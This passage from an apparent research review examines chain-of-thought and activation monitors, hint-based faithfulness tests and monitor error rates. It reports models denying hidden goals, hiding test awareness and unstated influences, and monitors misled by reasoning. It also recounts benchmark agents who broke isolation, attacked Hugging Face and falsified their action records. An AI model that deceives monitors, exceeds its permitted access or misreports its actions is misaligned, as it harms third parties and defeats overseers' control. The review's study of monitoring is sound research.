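In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would make a program underestimate the text's length and overflow the space set aside for it. The jury accepted this unanimously, but the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures its length, so there is no overflow.

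Two people agreed moderately on these labels ($\kappa$ = 0.56), but the jury's agreement with either person was only about 0.15. The task is difficult but not hopeless. Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the monitor had misjudged, so 42% is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary code. Missing information or an unfaithful trace still can't explain the failure, because the jury had everything it needed to judge the analysis.

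The other study used 398 factual questions, some with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The note changed 112 of the model's answers. GPT-5.4 was given the question, trace, final answer and answer key for 22 selected cases, and correctly sorted all of them into changed and unchanged. This doesn't show that the trace helped, because a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The model had given the professor's answer in every changed case and the right answer in every unchanged one.

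To find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect, the researchers used activation patching. They copied activations from a run without the note into a run with it, at a chosen place, and measured how far the model moved back toward the right answer:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. An $R$ of 1 means patching fully restored the original preference. If a place in the model carried the professor's influence, patching it should have restored more of the preference in cases where the answer changed than in matched cases where it stayed the same. Of seven tests, only an exploratory scan found such a place, and the effect disappeared in follow-up tests. The influence may be spread across the model, or the method may be unable to find it. Either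 way, detecting the behaviour did not require understanding how the model produced it.

### Stating what the evidence supports

Li and colleagues propose that every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should come with a "licensing statement". In it, researchers name the property they claim, such as faithfulness or monitorability, and the evidence they examined, which may be the activations, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, or an explanation written for users. They then list each link between that evidence and the conclusion, and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if some are assumed and the rest are supported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

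In their worked example, a university wants to check whether a tutoring assistant defers to false claims of authority. The example draws on the study with the professor.

| Intended use | Link it depends on | Status | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging swayed answers in cases like those tested | Trace and answer to monitor | Supported | Licensed |
| Treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning | Trace to answer | Assumed | Conditionally licensed |
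| Showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer | Model to trace | Unsupported | Not licensed |

Under this standard, Chacón Menke and colleagues have some support for the claim that their detector recognises written safety behaviours. A claim that it finds unwritten ones would depend on a link they have not established, and they would have to explain how to test it.

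The standard would make claims easier to compare, but it does not specify how much evidence counts as support. In the tutoring example, the link from "trace and answer" to the monitor counts as supported based on 22 selected cases in which the answer alone was enough. A reader who saw only "supported" might conclude that reading the trace had helped.

### Activation monitors on newer models

In principle, a monitor with access to activations and text can do at least as well as one with text alone. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that the possible gain is limited by how much the activations reveal about the behaviour that the trace doesn't. This limit applies to monitors that make the best possible use of their evidence, so it doesn't predict how well a real probe will perform.

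In at least some cases, a model's written reasoning omits relevant information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes could read a confident answer from a model's activations while its trace continued without disclosing that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases in which a hint influenced the model, the model did not acknowledge the hint anywhere in the text.

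Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much monitors gain from access to the computation that produced an answer. The monitors had to judge whether a user's hint had changed the model's answer to a moral question. Some received the original activations. Others received activations from the same model processing an altered version of the conversation, such as one with different formatting. Across four open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the original activations gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the best altered versions came within about 0.014, so most of the monitors' success apparently didn't depend on the original computation. The original activations often had a larger advantage when rewording the question changed how the hint affected the model. The researchers turned written reasoning off,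 so the study doesn't measure what activations add to a reasoning trace.

The best evidence that probes can detect something absent from the text comes from comparing models that give the same answer when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the transcript showed to be false. They then questioned eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had each learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. With the reasoning removed, the probes distinguished lies from honest denials with AUROCs above 0.90 for five of the eight versions.

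One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe caught only 2% of them, so an auditor who tested only that setting would find almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is a free user. A much simpler measure, how close the model came to admitting the lie instead of denying it, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for one of the main probes.

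The team also tested larger models working as agents, some with instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The text monitors didn't see the agents' reasoning, so these results don't show that probes work better than monitors that read it.

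Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind sentence labels more directly in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, with a much worse result. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On one set of exam questions, the original model remarked in 34.5% of traces that the question seemed like a test. The retrained model did so in 17%, yet it put the symbol in 99.7% of its answers.

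The symbol gave the researchers a label for test recognition that the trace didn't mention. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool for reading activations. Six of the probes came from traces in which the original model had written about being tested. None of the probes or other tools reliably predicted the symbol.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence against assuming that a detector built from written behaviour will also find unwritten behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues built the detectors on the original model, and retraining may have changed how the model represents tests. The symbol is also an imperfect sign that the model recognised a test. It appeared in only 5% of responses to one set of harmful prompts, although the original model wrote that it suspected a test in 14% of them.

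*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) helps explain how a detector can pass its tests and still track the wrong thing. If a probe's training examples come only from a model that follows instructions to tell the truth, "this is true" and "this is what I was told to say" always have the same label. The probe may learn either one, and nobody can tell which until the two conflict. In one experiment, two probes scored perfectly on held-out examples, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same further trials. The sentence labels are ambiguous in a similar way, because in every positive example the model both shows the behaviour and writes about it.

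The two kinds of evidence rarely overlapped in Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's report, 6.5% of turns in its behavioural audits showed awareness of a test only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. (TechRadar gave the total, 7.6%, as the figure for hidden awareness, so it seems to have included turns where the model mentioned the test.) Reading the text alone would have missed most of the suspected cases. But the internal tools found a clear signal in only about a quarter of the turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Some of the 6.5% may be false alarms, and there is no text to check them against.

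Companies already use activation monitors for a narrower purpose. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The best probes did about as well as a language model reading the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave fewer errors than either method alone. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Attackers who adapted to the probes still often got through.

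OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to its safeguards for GPT-5.6. After finding that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors of their reasoning when instructed to, the company also called for auditing techniques that examine more than the written reasoning. Detecting abuse by a user is easier than detecting a model's unwritten intentions, because people can read the user's request and label it. To train or test a detector for unwritten intentions, researchers first need another way to establish what those intentions are.

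## Monitors that judge a whole trace

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual monitor as a frontier agent that reviews another agent's actions and reasoning text. The typical monitor does not use activations. Its developers must decide what to show it, what to ask it, and how suspicious a case must look before anyone acts.

### From a transcript to a flag

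*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, 2026) tested monitoring on agents doing six software tasks, estimated to take between two minutes and four hours. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a side task. The monitor received the transcript and the main task, but not those instructions, and estimated the probability that the transcript should be flagged.

METR then set a threshold at which the monitor would flag 5% of "innocent" runs, in which the agent did only the main task. If $s(x)$ is the score of transcript $x$, the monitor flags $x$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$, with $\tau$ chosen so that

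$$\Pr\big(s(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ is innocent}\big) = 0.05.$$

Suppose ten of 200 innocent runs score 0.35 or more, so a threshold of 0.35 flags 5% of them. If the leap-year agent cheats and its run scores 0.30, the monitor doesn't flag it, even though it may have scored higher than most of the honest runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch it but also flag more honest runs. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as bad runs tend to score higher than good ones. But the 5% rate holds only for work that resembles the innocent runs, and honest work in deployment may look much stranger than six software tasks.

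Other monitors return a yes or no, and some do so while the model is still writing. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) runs alongside the model and treats each passage that ends in a blank line as a step. At each new step, it receives the original problem and all the steps so far. If it returns "True", a signal halts the model before the flawed reasoning can reach the answer.

Stopping a trace early is useful when the next step might delete a database, but it also gives the monitor many more chances to be wrong. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest trace of 139 steps (the average for DeepSeek-R1 in the study by Chen, Wu and colleagues) would finish without a false alarm with probability $0.99^{139} \approx 0.25$, so the monitor would halt about three honest traces in four. In practice, the monitor's errors within a trace are unlikely to be independent,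 which makes the problem smaller, but the false-alarm rate per trace can still be much higher than the rate per step.

### Whether to include the reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor that saw a model's reasoning and actions caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the actions. This made the case for giving monitors the reasoning look strong. A planted bug is very hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but much easier to find if the agent has written "Let's hack" beforehand. OpenAI also warned that penalising thoughts about cheating during training might not stop the cheating.

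A later test by AISI gave the opposite result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to monitor another, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated environment. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

OpenAI's system card reports the figures but does not explain them. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse that led the monitor to miss the violation. AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family miss the same kinds of problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame gives no false-alarm rates, so the monitor may also have become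 more lenient with all records, including honest ones. If so, a lower threshold might catch many of the missed cases.

The result comes from a single comparison of unknown size, which is too little evidence to conclude that monitors should ignore reasoning. Still, giving a monitor the reasoning does not necessarily improve its judgment, because the reasoning was written by the model being monitored. A cautious developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and send the case for review if either run flagged it, though this would produce more false alarms.

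### OpenAI's three kinds of test

To compare monitors, or to find out whether one model is easier to monitor than another, researchers need cases where they know the right answer from something other than the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the study *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. They fall into three groups according to how the researchers establish the right answer:

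- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. If the model's behaviour changes, the researchers know why, and the monitor has to find evidence of that influence in the trace.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.
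- **Outcome-property tests** use something that can be measured in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

An intervention test with the leap-year agent would add a remark that the work is due in five minutes and check whether the deadline led to the shortcut. An outcome-property test would check only whether the agent took the shortcut, which can be determined from the code. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

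The suite's score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the same as recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is, among cases without the property, the share that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Plain accuracy, like the raw agreement discussed earlier, can be high for a monitor that flags everything or nothing if most cases fall in one class.

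OpenAI compared its own models with three others whose full reasoning was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained. It concluded that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable", with overall scores that a later paper puts at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If a monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of case, a score of 0.75 means that it gets about 87% of each right. But monitorability was very low on at least one task, Scruples, which was designed to show whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

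Models that wrote more reasoning were easier to monitor. A developer can therefore run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger one with less, which can give similar capability and make monitoring easier. Doing so takes extra computing and slightly weakens performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, and one model's results differed noticeably from the rest.

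Stronger monitors also did better, and letting a monitor compute for longer helped more when it had the chain of thought than when it had only actions and answers. If a developer doesn't trust its newest model and wants an older, weaker one to monitor it, extra computing can make up for some of the difference in ability.

The team also tried asking the monitored model a follow-up question after it had finished, with its earlier reasoning still in context. One such question was "Did you do something sketchy?" Giving the monitor the model's new reasoning raised the scores, especially for models that had written little the first time. Giving it only the model's reply helped less. OpenAI infers that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more while thinking about how to reply. These were early experiments with a handful of questions.

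These results all concern models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's model card reports that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier ones, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

In many tests of monitoring, such as those using METR's side tasks, researchers instruct the model to do something in secret. Those instructions may make the model easier to monitor, because it has to think about them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compares the same influence with and without an instruction to hide it.

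The researchers gave seven reasoning models from 2025 an ordinary task, recorded the normal answer, then added an irrelevant detail that favoured a different answer. In one version, the user mentioned the detail in passing, such as one airline's poor labour record when choosing between flights. In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. The researchers kept the cases where the model's behaviour changed and counted how often a monitor built on GPT-5 detected the influence.

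The monitor had an easier task than it would in ordinary use, because it was told exactly which detail to look for, though not whether the answer had changed. On 120 cases, it agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

| Task | Instruction to act and conceal | Passing detail | Passing detail, with a developer's instruction to focus on what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
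| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Exam questions after examples whose answers share a position | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The models were bad at hiding an influence when told to, because they often mentioned the instruction to conceal it in the trace. They were far better at leaving out influences that nobody had told them to hide. On everyday choices, the passing details changed between 31% and 53% of answers, depending on the model, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those changes. The traces for these cases often justify the choice entirely by price or convenience, which gives a reader no reason to be suspicious.

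The last column of the table is more troubling for anyone who runs a product. The developer's instructions were well meant, and many companies would use similar ones to reduce bias. On everyday choices, they barely reduced the influence of the irrelevant details and mostly removed the evidence of it. In the rating tasks, the monitor often missed the influence when the model mentioned a detail and explicitly dismissed it, but the rating still moved. Most people would clear such a trace, as would a monitor that accepts the model's dismissal.

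The researchers also tested whether influence is easier to detect when it can only affect the model through written reasoning. They split the detail about an airline into a chain of facts about its owner and contractors and scattered these through the prompt, so that the model had to connect them. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This gives some support to the argument by Korbak and colleagues that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, though the monitor still missed about half the cases. Most of the models had to write out the connection once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached fifteen.

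The four tasks scored 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 on OpenAI's metric, so only the coding task reached the level of OpenAI's suite. The monitor had only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning, and the full text may have contained some of the missing evidence. More importantly, a model needs much less thought to be swayed by a remark about an airline than to plan sabotage. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor would miss a serious plot, though a better guide to how often it would miss biased hiring decisions or medical ratings, which can also do harm.

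Results across the wider research are just as uneven. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes that monitors have caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably but have had mixed success with sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It concludes that nobody can yet predict whether a monitor will catch a given kind of misbehaviour.

### Why most flags may be false

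Serious misbehaviour is probably rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor that scores well on tests may flag far more good traces than bad ones. Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 traces, of which 100 are bad. If its monitor catches 95% of bad traces and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag 95 bad traces and 9,999 good ones.

| | Bad traces | Good traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
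| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 0.9% of the flags are correct ($95 / 10{,}094$), or one real case for every 105 false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes nearly 1,700 hours. People who do this for long tend to start dismissing flags without reading them. At METR's 5% threshold, which is reasonable for comparing models in a laboratory, there would be 49,995 false alarms.

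This monitor has an excellent g-mean² of $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$. A monitor that catches only 70% of bad traces but wrongly flags just 0.01% of good ones has a much lower g-mean² of 0.70. However, it raises only about 170 flags, and 70 of them are right. Many safety teams would prefer the second monitor, at least for deciding which traces people should read. G-mean² doesn't account for how common bad traces are, so it is fair for comparing models across tests, but a company can't use it to tell whether a monitor will be usable.

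Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to establish. If a monitor raises no false alarms in $n$ independent honest runs, the upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes around 30,000 honest runs without a false alarm, far more than most published tests include.

One remedy is to check flags in stages. Suppose a second, slower monitor examines the 10,094 flags and confirms 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. People then have about 285 cases to read, and 30% of them are real. (Google DeepMind's cyber probes, described earlier, pass their uncertain cases to a language model for a similar reason.) These numbers depend on the second monitor not repeating the first one's mistakes. Two models from the same family may well flag the same honest traces and accept the same excuses for bad behavior.

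Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody reviews the traces a monitor doesn't flag. AISI built a monitor to count cheating in its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then tested the monitor on examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible, particularly since people searching by hand tend to find the blatant cases first.

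### Monitors in deployment

Developers already use monitors of this kind on real work, but outsiders know little about how well they perform. The best outside look so far is a pilot review that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research conducted of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff.

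They found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Benchmark scores don't capture this kind of failure, because even a monitor with a 95% detection rate detects nothing in a transcript it never receives. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards and was already expanding the system during the review. METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, so the public cannot judge how serious the flaws were.

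*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also notes that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to break a system, have found gaps in what monitors cover. It focuses instead on whether a monitor can use the traces it does receive. To do so, the monitor must be capable enough, avoid colluding with the model it monitors, and withstand biased reasoning that could mislead it even when the model isn't trying to. AISI's result with GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of a monitor being misled in this way.

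### Reading traces after an attack

Traces can also help people reconstruct an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why.

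Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which included the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not read all this in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable", using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Their classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the ExploitGym runs, so it may have been classifying some of its own traces.

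METR concluded that the agents probably broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal the answers to the benchmark. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the codes they needed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code. They hoped to find clues about how it worked in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

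OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents were attacking a real company to get around an obstacle that didn't exist, which seems hard to work out from their actions alone. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined in anyway, apparently because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

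METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning about the scorer. The evidence for this motive is fairly good, because many agents expressed it in their reasoning, and their messages to one another and much of their behavior were consistent with it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, but many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time, which could explain the drop equally well.

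The investigators couldn't test the motive by experiment because they had no access to the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI says was no longer available even to its own researchers. With access, they could have told fresh copies of the model that the scorer checked only the code, then seen whether the copies still attacked. The conclusion instead rests on what agents wrote and did, and it has the weaknesses of any explanation drawn from a trace.

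Some of the counts are much less certain than the account of the motive. A classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with their own records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents actually falsified records of their actions. The classifier missed some cases, including falsified records from the agent that had founded the message board. All the falsification that METR noticed was small in scale and easy to recognise as a test, but the investigators can't rule out more skilful falsification that they missed.

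A monitor that relies entirely on the action log can be misled by falsified records like these. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning, though, and their written plans to deceive the scorer stayed in the transcripts. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned that they didn't need to hide their reasoning from scorers, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, avoiding that training preserved some of the best evidence in the investigation.

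METR and OpenAI agreed to leave the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of the investigation, so the report does not cover whether a monitor could have stopped the attack. But the agents' reasoning included in the report suggests that a monitor reading it at the time would have had plenty to flag. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others.

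### Publishing the results

In a January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum called on the industry to develop and publish evaluations of monitorability. Once standard tests exist, it wants developers to run them and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also wants the scores to influence decisions, so a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum says that other considerations may override these recommendations, which leaves each company a lot of discretion.

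The proposed tests would measure the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a trace. These measures are useful, but *Transparency Disclosures* argues that the monitor's detection rate matters most, because a model can do well on every measure of its reasoning and still get past the monitor. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the number of cases and a description of what the monitor received. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of cases for the test in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 51% of the violations.

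## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A monitor can catch a cheating agent from its reasoning trace even if nobody knows whether that reasoning led to the cheating. The trace may be enough to raise an alarm, but it isn't enough to establish why a model rejected a job applicant or what it will do next time. Answering those questions requires changing the prompt or the trace and seeing what happens to the model's answer.

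### Planting a hint

The most common test uses a hint that the researchers control:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many traces in those cases mention the hint.

The hint was the only difference between the prompts, so it presumably changed the answer, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint is missing a cause.

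Suppose 120 answers move to the hinted option and 30 of their traces mention the hint. The raw rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. But a model that is unsure of a question may answer it differently each time, so some of these answers would have moved anyway. The options that nobody hinted at give a rough estimate of how many. With four options per question, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If 40 answers moved to those two, or 20 to each, then about 20 probably reached the hinted option by chance as well. The hint accounts for the other 100 switches, and the corrected rate is

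$$\frac{30}{120 - 20} = 30\%.$$

This assumes that none of the 20 chance traces mentions the hint. If five of them do, only 25 mentions come from traces where the hint changed the answer, and the rate is 25% again.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning increased the use of hints, models still mentioned using them less than 2% of the time. These figures became a major reason researchers doubted traces, but they describe models from early 2025.

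Young then repeated the test on twelve open models, with 498 questions. Depending on the model, a hint moved the answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs on average. When it did, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference. The kind of hint mattered more, as these rates from Young's main classifier show (other classifiers gave different ones, as described earlier):

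| What the hint claims | Answers it moved | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

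Models acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules far more often than those that involved social pressure. This is mildly encouraging for using monitors to catch cheating, but discouraging for using them to catch flattery or bias. But Young's wording was more explicit than Anthropic's, and the last hint told the model to use the information, which probably made it harder for the model to leave the hint out of its reasoning. Young also doesn't correct for answers that changed by chance. The models ran without random sampling, which removes much of the variation between runs, but almost any extra sentence in a prompt can change a model's answer to a close question.

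A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer learns much less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. It may also arise because answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever its content.

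The hint test discards every case in which the model doesn't switch to the hinted answer, and these are the majority. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of instances, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strong, since a model that ignored the cue has no influence to report. But the cue may have made the model less certain without changing its answer, and the test can't detect that.

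### Hints that arrive through a tool

The hints above were all part of the question, but agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of a hint matters on 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In each of their 5,000 prompts, the model could learn something about the user, such as political leanings, and slant its answer to match. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hint was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

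Gema and colleagues use a stricter standard than a mention. The trace has to record a decision to tailor the answer. They combine this with how often the answer follows the preference at all:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR}).$$

The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and the verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. The unverbalized adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision in the trace. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces record the decision, the UAR is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

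All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from tool output than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from user messages to tool output ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The UAR was also 3 to 21 points higher for tool output in every model.

Asking models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this last gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because they became worse at recording decisions based on the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

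The basic pattern also held under a second judge, although that judge found more recorded decisions in every model. A bigger concern is that each question has two sides, so a model may take the user's side for reasons unrelated to the cue. The researchers kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they didn't subtract these chance matches. If models simply attend less to tool output, more of the matching answers there would be due to chance, and their traces would record no decision to tailor the answer. This could explain part of the gap.

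The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to identify the answers that a preference had shaped. Its AUROC with the trace was 0.71 to 0.73. This was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with the context and answer alone when the cue was in the user's message, and the trace made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

A hint test can show that a trace left out one influence but provides little evidence about the rest of the trace. A model that doesn't mention the professor in its reasoning may still have used the chemistry it wrote down.

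### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measured what a sentence in the trace contributes by replacing it and letting the model continue. They used the twenty mathematics traces described earlier. Their model answered those questions correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, so a single sentence could change the result.

For each sentence $S_i$, the model finishes the trace 100 times from just after the sentence. It also finishes 100 times from just before it, so that it writes a new sentence $T_i$ in that position and carries on from there. The researchers then compare the two sets of final answers. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about whether the original mattered, so they keep only the runs where $T_i$ differs enough in meaning from $S_i$, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of the two sentences. The importance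 of the sentence is then

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\|Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Here $A$ is the final answer in runs that keep the sentence, $A'$ is the final answer in runs that replace it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of runs that keep the sentence and 30% of runs that replace it, and answers "20" in the rest. The score is then $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$.

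In one of the twenty traces, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20, but this counts a leading zero that should be dropped. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the model becomes steadily less likely to finish with the right answer. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chances improve sharply. It gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and works out why 20 was wrong.

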